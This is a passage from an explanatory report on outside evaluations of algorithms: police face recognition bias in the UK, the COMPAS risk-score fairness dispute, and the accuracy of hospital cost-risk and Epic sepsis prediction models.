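The person at risk from a false match is a lookalike in the database, whom police may then treat as a suspect. NPL also counted whose photographs came up in searches for people who were not in the database. When it ran equal numbers of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top candidates and white men 4%, although each group made up a sixth of the database. NPL then weighted the searches to match the people arrested, 69% of whom were white men. This raised white men's share of the top candidates to 29% and lowered Black women's to 9%. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm, though Black women's share of the top candidates was still about nine times their share of the searches.

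### The higher threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the disparity. The share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order lasted only until the following month. The council recorded that the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

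At 25,000 searches a month, the difference means that about 10,500 searches no longer gave officers a face to follow up. That drop is larger than NPL's results would suggest, since the software still found the right person 97.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.85 and 91.9% at 0.90. Picture quality probably explains part of the gap. NPL's photographs were in focus and mostly well posed, whereas a poor security-camera still gets a lower score even for the right person. Many of the lost matches may also have been false, because a potential match is any face that scores above the threshold.

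The two percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. To find out, the Home Office would have needed a test with poor-quality pictures of people whose identities were known. NPL's test could establish the disparity but not how many real suspects police would miss by reducing it.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use after the reversal. But the Home Office wrote that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, this is true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives were statistically significant.

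Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The software's age may have made this trade-off worse. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

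### Publication, and a regulator who had not been told

The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after police chiefs learned of the bias. At the 2024 rate, forces would have run more than 300,000 searches in that time. In the first half of 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported.

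The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only the week before publication. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO was already examining police use of face recognition and had published the first in a series of audits that August (ICO, 2025).

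NPL was independent of Cognitec and the police, and its test found a clear problem. But its client was the Home Office, which had chosen the software and was promoting its use. The forces that relied on the software learned of the bias early enough to argue over the threshold, while the regulator had no chance to question the return to the lower threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reported that the association of elected commissioners who oversee local forces also complained, saying that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but that this was "more by luck than design".

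When it published the report, the Home Office stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. Police had also reissued their training and guidance. These checks must remove some false matches, but NPL left them out of its test, so its report does not measure how many they remove or whether reviewers do equally well with all groups. The false matches are the faces the software scored as most similar, and some will look similar to a person too.

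By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, though the number of people they had questioned after a false match is unknown. In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that implicated retrospective face recognition, according to POST, the UK parliament's science and technology office.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office had by then chosen a new algorithm from IDEMIA, a supplier that also takes part in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and a gallery of about the same size. On IDEMIA's scale, which differs from the previous algorithm's, the highest-scoring false candidate had 3,051 points and the lowest-scoring correct match had 3,981. At any threshold between them, the algorithm found every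 volunteer in the gallery and returned no false matches. At least with these photographs, police chiefs no longer had to choose between usefulness and fairness.

Poorer pictures would lower the scores of correct matches, and a gallery a hundred times larger would raise the highest false score, so the gap between the two could close in real use. Finding no false matches among 60 Black women is also statistically compatible with up to about 5% of Black women being prone to one.

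The IDEMIA algorithm also showed some disparity at thresholds low enough to produce false matches. When the overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The ratio between these rates is much smaller than Cognitec's, and NPL did not find the variation between the six groups of women and men statistically significant. NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences are not significant, which is more likely with a small sample.

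The same caution applies to NPL's test of a live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, from Science & Technology in Policing, reports no significant differences at thresholds of 55 and 63, two of the three that NPL considered for operational use.

In its *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test, the Home Office promised to base the operating threshold partly on NPL's results and to monitor the service in use. It planned an operational trial for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year. It is unclear whether the switch has happened.

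### Audits and inspections in 2026

In March 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO, was still discussing the bias with the Home Office. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. It also said Essex Police had paused its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

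The regulator published the combined results of its audits in August. According to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, it had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The recommendations included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that compliance was worse for retrospective searches than for live recognition.

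The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectors' findings from November. In some cases, officers had relied too heavily on a potential match without enough further checks, which undermines the Home Office's main assurance. Some forces did not always record their use of the software, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

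The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share had been 14% under the higher threshold used in 2024. If matches were counted the same way both times, police were still searching at a much more permissive setting more than a year after they learned of the bias.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. It would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies.

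## Court risk scores: an evaluation built from public records

Journalists evaluated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts and jails use to predict reoffending. They obtained the scores given to defendants in one Florida county and compared them with the defendants' later arrests. They did not run the software themselves, whereas NIST and the National Physical Laboratory ran face recognition software on photographs they had chosen.

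COMPAS, made by Northpointe (which now trades as Equivant), turns a questionnaire and a defendant's criminal record into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of missing a court date. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied it, and much of the later research on algorithmic fairness grew out of their disagreement.

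### Matching scores to arrests

ProPublica explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County Sheriff's Office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. The sheriff's records included race, so ProPublica did not have to infer it.

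ProPublica counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, not counting traffic tickets and missed court dates. ProPublica took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. According to the guide, medium and high scores get more attention from supervision agencies than low ones, so ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a flag. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

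| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, and flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, but not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, but flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, and not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones among people who did not reoffend, and missed white defendants far more often among those who did. The samples are large enough to rule out chance. The disparity remained when ProPublica raised the threshold and counted only scores of 8 or more. The false positive rates then fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about three.

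ProPublica published its data and code, which let others find a mistake. The reporters had collected records up to 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica applied that cut-off only to people who had not reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

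The mistake does not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it hardly changes the false negative rates. But it inflates the share of flagged people who reoffended. With the corrected reoffending rate and the same error rates, that share falls from 61% to about 52% for the whole sample. The mistake therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact, but a judge relying on the published figures would have overestimated how likely flagged people were to reoffend.

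### The developer's reply

Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, reanalysed the same data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that similar shares of Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend. Judges have good reason to want this, because they need to know how much risk a score represents. They can't use an error rate that applies only to people who won't reoffend, because nobody knows at the hearing who those people are.

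ProPublica's own table largely supports the company's position on this point. Flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates, 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants. Among those with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffended, so a low score, if anything, understated the risk for Black defendants. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each group. Its concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that accounts for when people reoffend, was 62.3% for Black and 62.5% for white defendants in ProPublica's analysis.

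Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the score in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. None of the three worked for Northpointe, though Lowenkamp's employer, the administrative office of the federal courts, had developed its own risk tool.

By the company's standard, however, the scores in Broward did treat women differently. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

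### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many of them COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe started with the people COMPAS had flagged and asked how many reoffended. Both answers come from the same four counts, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they constrain each other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

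FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the tool is perfect or flags nobody who reoffends.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group p is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them. Those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 people who do not reoffend, or 43% of the other 500. In the second group p is 0.4. The tool flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 29%. In both groups 60% of flags are correct, but someone who would not reoffend is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the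 second.

In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some gap was unavoidable if flags were to be about equally reliable for both groups. The gap was wider than in the example because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

A developer can choose which of the three measures to leave unequal, but every choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that if flags were equally reliable for Black and white defendants (equal PPV) and the false positive rates were also equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. A developer could instead let PPV differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group, which Chouldechova thought might be the best option in some cases. But a court would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

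Which measure matters most depends partly on what happens to the people a tool flags. If a flag meant ten extra days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend about two days longer there, on average, than white defendants. If a flag meant help finding work, a false positive would do much less harm.

The identity shows that a gap must exist, but it does not justify a large one. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 7% instead of 43% and 29%. Much of the conflict between the two standards therefore comes from how often the tool is wrong.

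### What more access would have added

ProPublica had less than black-box access, because it could not submit an invented defendant and see the score. It still measured error rates, working from the scores the county had actually used, including any that were wrong because staff had mistyped an answer. A laboratory test of the software would have missed those errors.

ProPublica could not tell from the records why the scores differed by race. The day before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. ProPublica tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record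 and later reoffending.

That result depended on a guess about the formula. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands, which assumed that age made no difference within a band. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used the scores themselves to work out a more likely relationship between age and score. According to Northpointe's documentation, most factors could only raise a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no other risk factors, and these lowest scores should together show the effect of age alone. Northpointe's published equation implied a straight line, but the researchers found a curve that was steepest among the young.

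Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so a crude adjustment for age can make race look more important than it is. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS scores and found that adding race barely improved their predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal record. But much of the score remained unexplained, and they lacked the answers to the questions on work, education and drug use. They acknowledged that only the company could check their account.

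Northpointe replied that its equation was an informal description for practitioners and that the equation omitted the transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker's *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes this reply and treats it as nearly confirming the curve. With black-box access, an evaluator could have settled the question quickly by submitting the same questionnaire with different ages.

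Access to the questionnaires would also have exposed any data-entry errors. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether someone had entered his record wrongly or the formula gave it little weight.

Even full access to COMPAS would not have resolved the argument over fairness, because Chouldechova's identity applies to any score, secret or public. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unequal as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

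The secrecy still matters a great deal to individual defendants. Northpointe says every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but defendants do not. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's report, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge from Eric Loomis, who argued that he could not contest a score without seeing how the company calculated it. According to the AI Incident Database, the court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the outcome. It also required a written warning that the company kept the weighting of the factors secret.

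### Arrests as ground truth

Both sides measured reoffending by arrests, which miss many offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably reoffended without being caught, and police may also have arrested people who had done nothing.

Missed offences would distort the comparison between groups if police caught reoffenders from one group more often. Suppose police arrested nine in ten of the flagged Black defendants who reoffended but only eight in ten of the flagged white ones. The true reoffending rates among flagged people would be about 70% for Black and 74% for white defendants, reversing the order in ProPublica's table. The same problem weakens the company's defence. In the identity, a difference in p accounts for the gap in false positives,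 but p here is an arrest rate, which may differ between groups more than offending does.

Some researchers prefer to test scores against arrests for violent crime, which they consider the least biased measure available. ProPublica found a similar disparity in the violence score, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only 20% of the people flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent crime.

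Even arrests for violent offences may not be a neutral measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) examined violent offences recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Both the size of the racial differences in arrest and which group police were more likely to arrest depended on the type of crime, so no single correction will work in every case. According to the study, a tool can look fair when judged by rearrest but be unfair when judged by reoffending.

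Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate the offences that arrest records miss and how much those omissions distort a tool and its evaluation. Most research on racial bias in these tools, however, in effect treats arrests as an unbiased measure of crime, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024).

### Later tests of accuracy, and the scores in 2026

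ProPublica also found that COMPAS was only moderately accurate. Its concordance on the ten-point scale was 66.4%, slightly below the 68% in Northpointe's own study and short of the 70% that the company described as satisfactory. Zoukis, in *Risk Assessment Software*, describes 2018 research from Dartmouth College in which COMPAS's predictions were no better than those of people without legal training.

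Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the Dartmouth study, published in that journal, had no independent validation sample. It also said the researchers had wrongly described the risk score as using 137 inputs, when most of those questions identify a person's needs and play no part in predicting reoffending. Scientific American reported on a later study in which algorithms did outperform lay people once the researchers stopped telling participants after each guess whether they had been right.

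Simple public rules may do as well as more complicated models. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which short formulas based on age and past crimes did so. One rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant could check such a prediction without a lawyer or an expert.

COMPAS nevertheless remains one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, with users in hundreds of jurisdictions, according to Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026). In 2020 Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent, according to Rudin and colleagues, but Severson reports that the weights were still proprietary in January 2026.

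In a draft report for a New Mexico jail, Severson tested a different use of the tool, assigning detainees to security levels. Northpointe's own staff had done the previous validation there, in 2020. Severson matched COMPAS classifications to disciplinary records for 40,170 stays between 2021 and 2024. Staff recorded misconduct in 9.9% of minimum-security stays, 16.6% of medium-security stays and 26.6% of maximum-security stays. The AUC was 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, though reducing the score to three levels probably lowered it.

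Some of the difference between the levels arose because people at higher levels stayed longer and had more opportunity to break a rule. There were 235 infractions per 1,000 people per month at the minimum level, 240 at medium and 276 at maximum. Severson still supported continued use of the tool, partly because the odds of any infraction remained 2.35 times as high at the maximum level as at the minimum after adjustment for length of stay.

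The AUC was almost the same for women (0.581) and men (0.588), but at the medium level women had 284 infractions per 1,000 people per month and men had 230. Severson compared the tool's performance by age and sex, but not by race.

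## Hospital algorithms: evaluations built from patient records

ProPublica had COMPAS scores and records of later arrests, but not the questionnaires used to produce the scores. A hospital often has records of the information an algorithm used, the score it produced and what then happened to the patient. Using such records, one group of researchers traced a racial disparity to its cause, and another showed that a widely used warning tool missed two-thirds of the cases it was meant to detect. Both groups worked with or for a hospital that used the algorithm, so they were independent of the developer but not of the deployer.

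### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because these programmes are expensive, the systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores, as applied at a large academic hospital, without naming its developer. The sample was 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

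The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

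The algorithm did not use race, and scores and medical records alone would not have explained the gap. But the hospital's data also included the insurance claims that the algorithm used as inputs, and the researchers knew that its label, the outcome the developer had trained it to predict, was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

The score predicted cost with little racial bias. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that correctly predicted lower spending would therefore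 underestimate how ill these patients were.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. They tested each on patients left out of the training.

| Label | Black share of the 3% with the highest scores | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
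| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A model that predicted illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

The paper's larger and best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what training the algorithm on a new label would achieve.

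Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score. The difference was not statistically significant in the study's test.

An outside evaluator who adopted the developer's goal of predicting cost could easily have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on that basis. By that measure, this algorithm's scores would have looked both accurate and fair.

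### The developer's cooperation

The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. They then showed their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

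The developer's national data showed that the problem was not limited to one hospital, which the researchers could not have established alone. They continued working with the developer, unpaid, and hoped to include the change in a later version. The 84% figure comes from a trial on the developer's data, not from hospitals using a revised score.

Privacy law kept the researchers from publishing the patient records, so they released their code and an artificial dataset. Outsiders can use these to check the method, but not to find mistakes in the underlying records. An outsider did find a mistake in the data that ProPublica published.

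### Epic's sepsis warning at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that warns staff about patients at risk. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

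Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

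At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. About 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, and that staff might otherwise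 have missed the 183 patients. Epic and the researchers did not dispute that number, but they disagreed about whether it justified so many alerts.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

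### Whether the alerts came before doctors had acted

A warning is useful only if it arrives before staff suspect sepsis. Epic's original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. An evaluator who counted the resulting alert as a success would credit the model with the doctor's judgement.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much later scores affected the results. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they calculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis) as a sign that staff had recognised the illness.

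| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model, tested on the same patients, could therefore score very well or slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so even the score in the middle row reflects much that doctors already knew. Some decline is expected because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. But with an AUC of 0.47, the model gave doctors almost no help in spotting cases they had not yet noticed.

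Another study found that the original model was less timely than two simple checklists. The model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", according to the study, which is quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ damage and a suspected infection, and let each hospital retrain it on local records. Adoption has been slow. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

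Three evaluations from 2026 tested the new version. The largest, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) covered 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, to test the version without local training.

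| Evaluation | Trained locally | Staff saw the alerts | AUC | Correct alerts, at a threshold that catches about 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | No | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

This time the independent results agreed with the developer's figures. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 to one team, and the other team cites a range of 0.84 to 0.88.

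But the improvement since 2021 is smaller than it appears. The Michigan study covered only people admitted to hospital, whereas 68% of the visits at Mass General Brigham were by emergency patients who went home. These patients rarely have sepsis and are easy to rule out, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both versions on the same visits. The original scored 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site.

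The new model also depends less on what doctors already know. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition when they stopped at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test. They concluded that performance had not degraded significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

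Even a correct alert may come late. In the largest study, the typical alert preceded sepsis by 2 to 10 hours, depending on the health system. But when 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases, they recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*. An alert three hours before the patient meets that definition could therefore come four hours later than a clinician would have wanted.

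The usual AUC also doesn't show how staff experience the alerts, because most evaluators take the highest score from each stay and test whether it separates patients with sepsis from the rest. At Tufts, patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, for each hour of each stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. With this hourly method, the AUC was 0.62 instead of 0.86, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one instead of 6.

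Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff, as Wong, Currey and colleagues advise. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, which meant that an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct alert. The AUC fell to 0.53 in this simulation.

None of these evaluations measured whether the model saves lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* tried to measure this in one health system by comparing patients from before and after August 2024, when staff began to see the scores. In the four months that followed, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model based on earlier patients had predicted. But the difference may also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Sepsis was less common in the later period, which suggests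 that the patients, or the way staff recorded their illnesses, had also changed.

### Why one model performs differently in different hospitals

In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the original Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the individual hospitals' results for their review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. When most patients are very ill, those with sepsis stand out less. Dutta and colleagues saw the same effect within hospitals, where the revised model's AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and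 0.76 in intensive care.

The share of alerts that are correct tends to rise as sepsis becomes more common. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 11% of its alerts are correct at a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, and 31% are correct where 7% do. A hospital where sepsis is common can therefore have a lower AUC than other hospitals but a higher share of correct alerts.

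Differences in hospital routine also matter. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, where 10% were excluded, the figure would have been 54%.

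A threshold that works in one hospital may also fail in another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases the algorithm could score, while Emory needed a threshold of 37.

The choice of sepsis definition can change the results even within one hospital. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same visits and found 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 by the definition used for public health monitoring (AUC 0.85) and 2,366 by a version of the one used for hospital quality reports (AUC 0.94). A developer could therefore truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition chosen.

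The gap between Epic's reported results and those of outside evaluators also varies from model to model. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside evaluations of seven Epic models and pooled the results for the five models that had more than one. The original sepsis model averaged 0.65, far below the range Epic reported, and a model that predicts death within a year or so of care scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89. But a model for general deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported.

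### Unequal errors in the sepsis model

Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the revised model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group for which it performed much better or worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate. However, they compared AUCs, and groups with the same AUC can have different miss rates.

Tuttle and colleagues reported error rates at a fixed threshold. The model missed 40% of sepsis cases among Black patients and 37% among white patients, but the first figure came from only 77 patients, too few for the test to detect a modest gap. The differences by age were much larger. At the same threshold, the model missed 65% of cases in patients under 34 and 33% in those over 69, while it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the younger group and 32% of the older one.

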